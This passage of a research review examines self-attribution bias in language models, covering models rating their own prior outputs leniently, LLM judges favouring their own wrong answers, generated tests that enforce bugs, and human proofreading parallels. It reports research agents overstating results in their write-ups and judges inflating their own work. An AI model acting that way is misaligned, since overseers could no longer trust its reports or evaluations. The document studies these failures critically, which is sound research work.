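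With Llama-3.3-70B on mathematics, that share was 0% when the claim appeared only in the model's reasoning and 87% when it also appeared in memory. Repeating the claim as a calculator's output raised the share by only 3 points, so moving an error outside the model's reasoning is not always enough. Each result is based on only 30 problems.

The comparison also adds a second copy of the claim, which may draw attention to it regardless of the label. A further test on Qwen2.5-72B supports this, because setting the claim apart with brackets or tags accounted for some of the improvement and the label for the rest. The models also often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants the answer, but it makes the models poor evaluators, because a person relying on the review wouldn't learn that the earlier claim was wrong.

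Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They treat an error as a disturbance that passes through the model's internal states as it writes. Whether the disturbance grows or shrinks depends on a quantity called the spectral radius, ρ. They argue that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then persists and shapes the model's predictions of what comes next, so the model cannot detect it.

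Petrova and Vejsiu also derive that a word like "Wait" triggers a correction only if its strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). They report that their predictions closely match measured blind spots. But a correction is needed only when ρ is 1 or more, and the threshold is then zero or negative, so any word with any effect at all would cure the blind spot. The formula therefore cannot explain why "Wait" works better than "However".

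### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested what models decide when they cannot see their first answer, as psychologists would like to do with people who cannot remember theirs. They mainly used Gemma 3 12B. The model answered a two-option question about a city's latitude. The researchers then either told it another model's supposed answer and that model's accuracy, or gave it no advice, and asked for a final answer. The model could see its first answer in half of the runs, and "xx" replaced that answer in the rest.

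The model changed its answer in 32.5% of runs when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice contradicted the first answer, it changed its answer in 85.0% and 39.2% of runs, respectively. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when those answers were visible.

In an easier task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time, so it was still reading the question rather than simply copying that answer.

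Whether a model is wrong to stick to its answer depends on what it has just learned. The researchers compared the model's confidence with that of an ideal reasoner who starts from the model's initial confidence and gives the advice the weight its stated accuracy warrants. This table shows how far the model's confidence in its first answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above or below the ideal.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
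|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

When the model received no advice, seeing its own answer made it far too confident, although the answer contained no new information. When advice contradicted an answer the model couldn't see, it reacted about 2.6 times as strongly as it should have. Seeing the answer brought its reaction closer to the ideal, because the overconfidence partly offset the overreaction. Anyone who challenges a lenient model's work to correct it should expect the model to abandon some sound work too.

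In another version, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the first answer had come from a different model. The effect disappeared, with the model changing the answer in 33.2% of runs when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is hard to reconcile with Khullar and colleagues' finding that the stated author made little difference.

These results may be compatible because the two teams changed the label in different settings. Khullar's team changed it on patches in a new conversation, where there was already little bias. Kumaran's team changed it in a setting that normally produced a strong bias. Perhaps "another model wrote this" can cancel an existing bias, but "you wrote this" cannot create one. The tasks also differ a good deal, since Kumaran's team asked for a choice between two possible latitudes for a city and Khullar's team asked for a rating of a piece of software.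 Testing both labels in both settings, on the same task, would show whether this explanation is right.

### Commitment in the human sense

Khullar's team compare self-attribution bias to human commitment, and Kumaran's team attribute their result to a drive for self-consistency. The behaviour is similar, but people in Staw's experiment had a reason to defend their choice, and a request to rate the previous patch gives a model no comparable reason. If models become committed in the human sense, being responsible for a failing decision should also affect their behaviour.

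In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's investment task to OpenAI's o4-mini, with 500 runs in each of the four conditions. When the first investment had gone badly, the model gave the same division $4.65 million of a new $20 million if it had made that investment itself, and $5.18 million if it had inherited the decision. When the first investment had gone well, the figures were $14.41 million and $14.19 million. The model invested more after good results, and responsibility for a failure made it slightly less willing to continue.

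This does not prove that o4-mini is free of the bias. The prompt for the responsible model added that senior management was watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgement, which could encourage caution. The task is also famous, and the researchers kept even the original years, 1967 and 1972. A model trained on accounts of the experiment might give the answer expected of a sensible investor.

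In another study, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. When that investment had bad results, the model never endorsed a plan to put the new money into the same division. But it endorsed switching to the other division only 12.6% of the time, so it may simply have been reluctant to endorse anything.

Pairs of agents behaved very differently. Barkett and colleagues had two copies of the model exchange three rounds of messages about a failing investment. When the copies were peers who had to decide together, they escalated in 249 of 251 runs (99.2%). When one was in charge and the other only advised, they escalated in 46.2% of runs.

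This striking contrast should worry anyone who expects two agents to correct each other. But it is weak evidence of commitment, because every pair was responsible for the first choice and every pair saw bad results. Without pairs that had inherited the investment, we can't tell how much of the escalation came from having chosen it. Two agreeable agents might settle on whichever plan one of them proposed first. The published figures are also inconsistent. The average share of money for the consumer division is given as 46.2% in one arrangement, 99.2% in the other and 48.7% overall, but the two groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 73%.

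In the last study, o4-mini role-played a vice-president who had championed one division for more than twenty years. The division was failing, and the character's stock options depended on it. The character was also going through a divorce and paying for a child's college education. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in more than 97% of runs.

This experiment cannot isolate the effect of commitment. The model had not made the earlier decision itself, because the story supplied it. The character also stood to gain financially from supporting the division, so a selfish but clear-headed executive might have done the same. And a model that writes convincingly in character will do what such a person would plausibly do. To find out which of these mattered, the researchers would have needed separate versions of the story that left out the stock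 options, the family troubles or the long history with the division. They ran only one version. They also compared the result with an even split of the money, which an impartial investor would not choose when one division is doing better.

Some evidence suggests a closer human parallel. A team led by Mahzarin Banaji and Steve Lehr tested whether GPT-4o behaves differently when it appears to have had a free choice, as people do. PsyPost's *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* likens the result to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict.

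Self-attribution bias may be mostly a habit of staying consistent with earlier text, which fits the evidence better overall than a more human explanation. Telling o4-mini that its job depended on an earlier choice did not make it defend that choice, whereas moving a patch from the user's message to the model's previous reply was enough to change several other models' ratings. Models learn from a great deal of text in which speakers' later remarks agree with their earlier ones, and Tsui's experiment shows that training on more examples of self-correction weakens at least one related habit. This explanation remains a guess, because the studies used different models and measured different things.

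### Research agents' reports on their own results

The experiments so far use short tasks, but companies increasingly want agents to run whole research projects and report the results. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested such agents in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents had not seen the human method, which lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes.

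The experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method brings, but the agents overstated the results in their write-ups.

These agents had designed the method, run the experiments and written the report, so it is hard to say what went wrong. An agent might have overrated its method because the method was its own. It might also have misread noisy results, reported only its best run, or learned in training that people prefer good news. Models can also overrate work they did not do. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the reviewers were far too optimistic about patches they had not written.

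*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found a pattern that looks more like escalation. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. One recurring failure was that the agents were bad at backing out of dead ends. This too could reflect a lack of skill, since an agent that cannot recognise a dead end will stay in it no matter who chose the direction.

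Staw's design would help separate these explanations. Halfway through a project, the experimenters could copy all the files and results and give them to a second agent running on the same model, without the first agent's conversation. Both agents would then decide whether to continue the project, and each would write a report on the same data. If the second agent's report was just as inflated, the first agent's history with the project would not explain the inflation.

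## Familiarity with what the work was meant to say

Commitment gives people a motive to think well of their plans, but a builder can also miss a fault without any motive. Someone who knows what a text or program should contain may see that instead of what is there. Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, give the example "The best part of student like is socializing." The writer meant "student life" and may read "like" as "life" every time.

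### How prediction hides an error

Readers predict the next word from the ones they have just read. Eye-tracking studies have found that readers spend less time looking at words they expect. If a quick look is enough to confirm the guess, the reader takes in the intended word and misses a wrong letter in it.

Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, tested whether people miss more errors in predictable words. They gave students a 14-page biography of Al Gore containing 40 misspelled words that still sounded like the correct ones. Some students saw "systim" after "solar", which makes "system" easy to predict, and others saw it after "cosmos", which does not. The 71 students in the analysis missed about 20% of the misspellings in predictable words and 14% of those in less predictable ones.

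These students had not written the biography and had nothing to gain from its being correct. They expected questions about the content and so were reading for meaning, which is why the researchers told another 52 students to concentrate on finding errors. This group caught almost the same share of misspellings overall, and still missed them more often in predictable words. The effect is modest, but these readers were guessing from only a few words of context. An author already knows what the sentence is meant to say and can presumably predict much more.

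A stricter pass mark does not help evaluators catch errors they don't notice, and nothing warns them that they missed any. *Metacognition and proofreading* (2019) found that both younger and older proofreaders were overconfident about their performance.

### Proofreading one's own writing

Daneman and Stainton asked people to spend 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later, participants proofread their own essay, an unfamiliar essay by someone else, or someone else's essay after studying an error-free version. They caught fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar ones, but they caught more errors in other people's essays when they had first studied the error-free version.

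So familiarity helped in one case and apparently hurt in the other. This may be because studying a correct version gives a proofreader something to compare the text with, while writing an essay makes its content so predictable that the writer barely looks at the words.

A second experiment used a two-week delay. Its results led Daneman and Stainton to conclude that the authors' disadvantage probably came from extreme familiarity rather than from anything special about knowledge people generate themselves. If so, the disadvantage should fade as authors forget what they wrote. But the two delays are too far apart to give much idea of how long an author needs to wait.

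Later studies of familiarity conflict, according to Harris and Perfetti's review. Levy found in 1983 that reading a passage beforehand made proofreading faster and more accurate, whereas Pilotti and Chodorow found in 2012 that familiarity made people miss more errors. Pilotti and Chodorow suspected that the materials mattered, because Levy used whole essays and they used separate sentences. In other experiments by Pilotti and colleagues, people got better at noticing misspellings after typing out a passage, but not after using its information to write their own essay. Composing a text therefore seems to affect proofreading differently from having seen it before.

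### The curse of knowledge

A text with no slips can still fail because its readers don't know something its author does. To judge whether it is clear, the author has to estimate how a less informed person would understand it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) showed that people are bad at a similar estimate.

They first had 51 business students predict the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from investment reports. Other people then saw the same reports along with the actual earnings, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. The actual earnings were no help with this, since the first group had not known them. The researchers described the guesses with a simple formula:

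guess = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × first group's average prediction

A person who ignores the actual earnings has a w of 0, and one who assumes everyone could foresee them has a w of 1. If the first group predicted $3.40 a share on average and the company earned $3.66, a guess of $3.53 is halfway between the two, so w is 0.5.

According to one of the reports, for example, an acquisition had cut Diamond Shamrock's 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share, and the effect should be smaller in 1980. Earnings then rose from $3.37 to $3.66. The remark about the acquisition looks like an obvious clue to someone who knows about the rise, but a reader who doesn't may pass over it.

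The informed guesses leaned towards the actual earnings even though the researchers paid a dollar for each guess within 10% of the right answer. There was no unpaid group for comparison, so the bias might have been worse without payment. Revealing the right answer after each guess did not reduce the bias, but the two groups had only 19 and 13 people, which may have been too few to detect a small benefit. Letting people trade on their guesses in a market cut the bias by about half.

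A programmer deciding whether an error message is clear has to make a similar guess about its readers. Forecasting earnings is a very different task, so the bias may be larger or smaller for programmers. But the result suggests that builders will overestimate what a newcomer understands even when they try hard to imagine the newcomer's point of view.

### Tests that confirm what the tester expects

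A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected answer. Because a computer makes the comparison, the tester cannot misread the output the way a proofreader misreads a word. The tester can still miss failures by letting expectations determine, before the test runs, which inputs to try and which answers to count as correct.

*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people mostly tested the functions mentioned in the specification, the written description of what the program should do, and rarely tried things it left out. *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994) found the same tendency whether or not the program contained errors. More expertise and fuller specifications only partly reduced this tendency.

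Testing only the expected uses of a program can look thorough. *How do students test software units?* (2021) describes Edwards's analysis of tests that students wrote for a programming assignment. On average, the tests ran 95.4% of the branches in the code (the alternative paths a program can take) but detected only 13.6% of the bugs in the class's programs. Almost all the students had tested only the default scenario. However, their grade depended on how many branches their tests covered, so they had a reason to stop there.

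Time pressure may not be the main cause of confirmatory testing. Salman and colleagues, cited in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), found that time pressure did not significantly increase such testing. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of earlier research, links confirmatory testing to more defects in released software.

None of these studies shows that authors test worse than outsiders. An independent tester who relies on the same specification may well overlook the same unmentioned cases.

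Language models have a related problem when they infer the correct behaviour from the code they are testing. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had 11 models write tests for 318 pieces of Java code containing real bugs, and for the corrected versions. They then ran each test on both versions. A test that passes on the buggy code and fails on the corrected code treats the bug as correct behaviour. Such tests made up 3.84% of those written from buggy code, compared with 0.46% of those written from corrected code. Of the tests written from buggy code, 2.98% exposed the bug, compared with 8.51% of those written from corrected code.

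The models had not chosen or written this code, so they had no reason to defend it. Models set to reason before answering were misled more often than the others.

The most effective remedy was to have a model describe what the code was probably for, then write tests from that description alone. This raised the share of bug-exposing tests from 2.98% to 4.50%. When the code was left next to the description, the share rose only to 3.17%. A description of what the code is for therefore helps a tester, as long as the tester doesn't also see the faulty code that contradicts it.

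A test that treats a bug as correct can stay in a project for a long time. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) tracked such tests as faults accumulated in a program, with up to 24 present at once. At the end, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a test enforcing them. A developer who fixes one of these faults will see a test fail and may conclude that the fix is wrong.

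### Builders compared with fresh testers

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) compared a builder's tests with those of a newcomer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans, along with its own tests. The same model then wrote tests in a new conversation, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. Sion and April ran all the tests on versions of the services that contained 46 deliberate faults in total, and repeated the experiment five times. The table shows the average percentage of faults detected.

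| Service | Builder's own tests | Fresh tester, specification only | Fresh tester, specification then code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and payments | 77.1 | 84.3 | 92.9 |
| Room booking | 84.7 | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Equipment loans | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| All | 85.1 | 90.6 | 95.4 |

Every program the builder finished was correct, so it had understood the task, but it failed to test subtle cases that it had got right. For example, the payment service gives each payment a key so that it can recognise a repeated request and not charge twice. The key has to belong to the user, not to a single login session. The builder implemented this correctly in every run, but its tests never caught the faults that tied this key, or a similar marker for browsing through documents, to the session. The fresh tester caught them in 6 of 10 attempts.

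Familiarity is a plausible reason, because a builder that has already dealt with a case may no longer treat it as something that could go wrong. But the researchers also helped the fresh tester in the last column by showing it altered versions of the program that its tests had failed to catch and letting it write more tests. The specification-only tester had no such help, so its 90.6% is the fairer comparison with the builder's 85.1%. Even that gap might exist because testing was the tester's only job.

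The fresh tester also raised more false alarms. Its tests would have blocked 8 of the 15 finished programs, all of them correct, even after the researchers allowed for a defect in their own testing software. Fewer than 1% of the tester's tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a release.

### Where authors have the advantage

Some errors are visible only to someone who knows what was intended. If a report gives a figure of 17 where its author meant 71, an outsider sees a plausible number. Likewise, a program that follows a wrong specification looks correct to an outsider.

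There is less direct evidence that authors find faults outsiders miss. In Sion and April's main analysis, the builder's tests did better than the fresh tester's on one of the 46 faults, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers corrected for the defect in their software.

Authors do seem to be better at repairing their own work. Wilson (2021), in *Mea culpa*, summarises a study by Zhu and Godfrey of simple bugs in Java programs, which found that developers fixed their own bugs faster than other people's and tended to deal with other issues in the same change. But somebody had already found these bugs, so the speed of the repair doesn't show who would have noticed them first.

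### Telling familiarity from commitment

Familiarity with a plan is hard to separate from attachment to it, because the person who chose the plan usually also knows it well. But if familiarity makes people miss faults, a builder with no attachment to the work should still miss them. For example, a programmer who had to implement a design they disliked would have little reason to defend the result, but would still know exactly what each line was supposed to do.

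Honesty and rewards should also matter less, because they can lead people to report only the faults they have noticed. Consistent with this, the bias persisted despite payment in Camerer and colleagues' experiment, and Harris and Perfetti's instruction to concentrate on errors did not work. A reward could still help if it led people to switch to checking a text letter by letter.

Time away from an essay should help its author spot errors, because the author forgets the wording while remaining responsible for it. But pride in the essay may also fade over two weeks, so either change could explain an improvement. An unfamiliar format, such as a strange typeface, would be a cleaner test because it makes the words harder to anticipate without giving the author less reason to defend them.

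## Models comparing their own answers with others'

A model judge often chooses between two answers to the same question, one of which it wrote in an earlier conversation. Developers use these comparisons to rank models and to select answers for training. The judge usually sees both answers in the user's message, without their authors' names. The text's position in the conversation, which is the cue that matters most for self-attribution bias, therefore doesn't show the judge which answer it wrote.

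A model judge comparing its own output with another's may favour its own beyond what quality justifies. This tendency is called self-preference, though *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) notes that some researchers call it self-enhancement bias.

### Recognition and predictability

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) linked models' preference for their own answers to their ability to recognise them. Models comparing summaries of news articles picked out their own more often than they would have by chance. The researchers then gave the models extra training that changed this ability, and found that the models that recognised their own summaries best also favoured them most.

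Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered a simpler account, in which the judge likes text that it finds predictable. They measured predictability by perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a particular model. As a model reads, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Perplexity depends on the probabilities p it gave to the n words that actually came:

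perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gave the three words of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model was about as unsure as if it had faced four equally likely words each time.

A model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it, meaning the text is predictable to that model. If the model also rates predictable text more highly, it will favour its own answers even without recognising them, and it should favour another author's equally predictable answers just as much. Consistent with this, Wataoka and colleagues found that model judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the judges had written it.

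A judge may favour its own answers because it recognises them or because it finds them predictable. These explanations are hard to separate, since low perplexity is one of the cues a model could use to recognise its own text, but they suggest different remedies. Disguising the author's style should help if recognition is the cause. If predictability is the cause, a disguised answer that the judge still finds predictable would keep its advantage.

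### Separating bias from merit

A model that writes better answers should prefer them, so often voting for its own answers does not prove bias. Researchers need an independent way to tell which answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, where a program can check the answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, largely because those answers were right. But when stronger models were wrong, they were also more likely than weaker models to favour their own wrong answers.

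Even with a standard of correctness, an overall average can hide the problem. Suppose a judge's answer is the better one on 80 of 100 questions. The judge votes for itself on 76 of those 80, and on 8 of the 20 where its answer is worse. Its total of 84 votes for itself is only 4 too many, because the 4 good answers it rejected offset half of the 8 bad ones it accepted. For someone worried about misses, only the 8 out of 20 matters, and recent studies concentrate on that figure.

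That figure is also hard to interpret, because the 20 questions are the ones the judge got wrong, so it probably finds them hard to judge too. A judge that has no idea which answer is right will vote for its own about half the time, as it would for anyone else's wrong answer. It may also make the same mistake again when judging. A model that gets 12 as its answer will tend to prefer whichever response ends in 12.

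### Substituting another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for question difficulty in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They chose questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a reference model's, and measured how strongly the judge preferred its own answer to the reference answer. They then repeated the comparison with the same reference answer, but replaced the judge's answer with one from a third model that had also failed on the question. The question was therefore just as hard, but neither answer was the judge's own.

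For each question, the measure of self-preference is

surplus = s(own wrong answer) − s(other model's wrong answer)

where s is the probability that the judge votes for that answer over the reference answer. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the two, because judges are sensitive to order. If several other models had failed on a question, they averaged over those as well.

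Suppose that on one question the judge gives its own wrong answer a probability of 0.45, and gives two other models' wrong answers 0.40 and 0.30. The other models' average is 0.35, so the surplus is 0.10. On a second question, the judge gives its own wrong answer 0.30 and another model's 0.34, for a surplus of −0.04. Over the two questions, the judge's apparent self-preference falls by about 92%, from 0.375 when measured by average support for its own wrong answers to 0.03 when measured by average surplus.

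Roytburg's team applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery's and Chen and Wei's teams. They made 37,448 comparisons using 16 models and nine collections of tasks, then tested statistically whether each judge's average surplus was reliably above zero.

### How much of the effect disappears

The main result is that the judge's uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, and that about half of the results lose statistical significance. But the paper's descriptions of these figures are inconsistent. The introduction attributes the 89.6% to uncertainty, which matches the conclusion's statement that only 10.4% of self-preference exceeds the control. According to the abstract, however, 51% of the earlier examples remain significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass". Read literally, this attributes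 the 89.6% to the results that remain significant, not to uncertainty.

The detailed results support the introduction. They cover 54 combinations of judge and task, four of which involve news summaries. In the other 50, the percentage reductions average almost exactly 89.6%, the judges' support for their own wrong answers averages about 39%, and the surplus averages about 5 points. Of all 54 results, 28 remain significant, which is consistent with the 51% in the abstract.

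A plain-language summary on the conference's page for *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* gives a third version, saying that 89.6% of reported instances show no real self-preference. That can't be right if about half of the results remain significant. The 89.6% is the average size of the reduction, not the percentage of instances.

The control removes more than uncertainty, because it subtracts every vote that another model's wrong answer would also have received, including votes by a judge that was confidently mistaken. Roytburg and colleagues measured uncertainty more directly, using entropy, which is highest when a judge is split evenly between two answers and zero when it is certain. Judges that were unsure about their own wrong answers were about equally unsure about other models' wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.85. This makes uncertainty a plausible explanation for much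 of the effect, but it doesn't rule out shared mistakes.

### The bias that survives

Judges vary widely around these averages. In the table, AlpacaEval is a collection of everyday requests, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and MATH500 is a set of math problems. The third column gives the judge's average probability of voting for its own wrong or inferior answer.

| Judge | Task | Support for own wrong answer (%) | Surplus (points) |
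|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval | 39.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | MATH500 | 42.7 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2 | −17.8 |

The smallest Qwen model had the highest raw figure of the eight judges on AlpacaEval, but at 49.8% it was about what random choice would give, and none of it remained after the control. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest raw figure and the second-highest surplus. It was better at recognising a superior answer, but noticeably worse at it when the inferior answer was its own. A developer choosing a judge by the raw figure would have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

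Larger models tend to show more of the bias. On MMLU, the surplus for the five Qwen2.5 models rises steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 19.3 points at 72 billion. This agrees with the earlier finding by Chen and Wei's team about strong models that make mistakes. One reason might be that small models guess when they can't answer a question, while large ones reach a definite wrong answer and stick to it.

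Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis on mathematics, programming and MMLU using only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. If the judge favoured its own responses only because it agreed with their conclusions, it should rate these substitutes just as highly. For Qwen2.5-32B, the surplus barely changed, at 11.8 points compared with 11.6 for all substitutes. So the text itself seems to matter, though the judge could be either recognising its own writing or favouring text it finds predictable. Its own explanation is probably both more recognisable and more predictable to it than another model's explanation of the same mistake.

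A second, less reassuring check used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B's surplus fell by two-thirds, to 3.9 points, with an equally large standard error. The researchers consider their alternative methods consistent with the main one but noisier. Still, the size of the drop for this judge means that some of the original surplus may have come from comparing its mistakes with less convincing mistakes by other models.

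The same problem may explain why GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supported other models' inferior news summaries about 18 to 23 points more than their own. All the substitutes came from newer models, so they may have been much better than the judges' own summaries even though both lost to the reference. A preference for the better summary would not show that GPT-4 is biased against its own writing. Still, under this control, the results give no support for self-preference on news summarization, the kind of task on which Panickssery's team linked self-preference to self-recognition.

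Another limitation is the small number of failures. Qwen2.5-72B got only 20 of the mathematics questions wrong, and Qwen2.5-7B only 29. The smaller model's surplus of 9.4 points just missed statistical significance, but that isn't evidence of no bias. On open-ended tasks such as AlpacaEval, no program can check which answer is better. The researchers relied on a majority vote of three other models, so Gemma-2-9B's 22.9 points may partly reflect a difference in preferences between Gemma and those three.

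Having models reason before giving a verdict did not reliably reduce self-preference. Chen and Wei's team had found that it reduced the harmful kind. With the new control, reasoning lowered Llama-3.3-70B's surplus on MMLU from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but raised Qwen2.5-14B's on mathematics from −2.8 to 18.4. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that two models trained to reason at length gave their own answers more wins than an outside standard did, and that their bias was not necessarily smaller than an ordinary model's.

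### Why self-judging remains risky

The 89.6% figure doesn't justify letting models judge themselves, because the control changes how the bad votes are explained but doesn't prevent them. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-32B gave its own wrong answer an average probability of 67.6% when the alternative was right. About 17 points of that were surplus, and without them the judge would still give the wrong answer an average probability of about 50%.

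Across the 50 results that exclude news summaries, a judge comparing 100 of its own wrong or inferior answers with better ones would choose its own about 39 times on average. Removing self-preference entirely would lower this to about 34, a difference that anyone using the verdicts to decide what to publish would hardly notice.

A model that doesn't favor its own answers would still be poor at checking them, because its mistakes are concentrated on the questions it understands least. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of questions correctly but fail on different ones. Each would be a poor judge of its own failures but could be a good judge of the other's, so having them check each other's answers would catch more mistakes even if neither favored its own. This benefit depends entirely on the models failing on different questions, which a developer would have to measure.

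The control still helps the developer choose a remedy. If a judge supports other models' wrong answers as often as its own, hiding the author won't help, and the developer needs a more capable judge or an outside check, such as running the code. If the judge supports its own wrong answers much more often than other models', as Llama-3.3-70B did on MMLU, it is worth using a different model as the judge or trying to disguise the author.

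### Hiding authorship

Most tests of self-preference don't tell the judge who wrote each answer, so the bias they find must come from something in the answers themselves. Labels can add to it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports that labelling answers as the judge's own or another's biases verdicts in both directions. Removing the author's name is therefore an obvious first step, but it would not remove the bias found in the unlabelled tests.

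In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to hide who wrote each answer by changing its wording. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but it returned when they removed most of the differences in style between the answers. If recognition were the only cause, this more thorough disguise should have reduced self-preference further. Mahbub and Feng suggest that a model can recognise its work at several levels of meaning as well as by its wording.

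A simpler possibility is that the judge prefers its own answer because it agrees with the content. Two answers in the same style differ mainly in what they claim, and the judge already chose one of those claims when it wrote its answer. Paraphrasing doesn't change the claim. The improvement from synonyms is also hard to interpret, because an awkward synonym can make an answer worse. The judge might then vote for its altered answer less often even though it still recognises it. Making the same kind of change to a third model's answer would show how many votes are lost to awkward wording.

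When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to Mahbub and Feng's reading-comprehension task, two of the three judges favoured their own wrong answers less than other models' wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B by 6.5 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 7.6. Only Llama 4 Scout favoured its own, by 6.5 points. The first two judges therefore had no preference based on authorship that paraphrasing could remove. A test of paraphrasing should start with judges that do favour their own wrong answers and measure whether that preference falls.

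Disguising an answer also causes problems when style is part of what the judge should assess. A paraphrase can correct clumsy writing or blur a precise technical claim, so the judge evaluates something the author didn't write. Code is easier to disguise, because a program can rename variables and change the layout without affecting what the code does. That would hide some of the author's habits, but not the choice of method.

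### Tests on newer models

The judges in the control study are old by the standards of late 2026. Three other studies from 2026 include some newer judges, but none uses the same control.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models check answers against individual yes-or-no requirements. Some were as simple as "no commas", and others were tests that a piece of code had to pass. A program knew the right verdict in each case. The researchers compared how often a judge missed a failed requirement in its own work and in that of unrelated models:

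ratio = miss rate on own work ÷ average miss rate on unrelated models' work

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On code, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20.15 for GPT-5. On the simple writing instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those were statistically significant. So making a requirement objective doesn't guarantee that a model will judge its own answers fairly.

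GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it probably missed very few of other models' failures. If it missed 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models', its ratio would be 20. GPT-5 also fails mainly on hard problems, whereas weaker models fail on easy ones too, and their failures are easier for GPT-5 to spot. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after they control for difficulty and judge quality, but the formula that gives GPT-5 a ratio of 20 doesn't adjust for difficulty. Part of that ratio is probably due to the same effect that Roytburg's team found.

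Judges favored their own answers considerably more when they compared two answers directly than when they scored one answer at a time or checked it against separate requirements. A direct comparison may make it easier for a judge to recognize its own answer. A majority vote of five judges from different developers reduced the bias but did not remove it.

For medical advice, where the requirements include things like tone, the researchers used the panel's majority verdict as their standard. GPT-5 rated its own performance about 4 points higher than the panel did, and for some models self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. A few points can easily change the order of the leading models. The bias was stronger for requirements about communication or emergency referrals than for those about accuracy.

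Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for pairs of equally good answers. Two strong models scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions on a ten-point scale, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar. A fair judge should not consistently favour either answer in such a pair, so the researchers measured how often each judge chose its own answer, then subtracted a baseline from comparisons that didn't include the judge's own answer.

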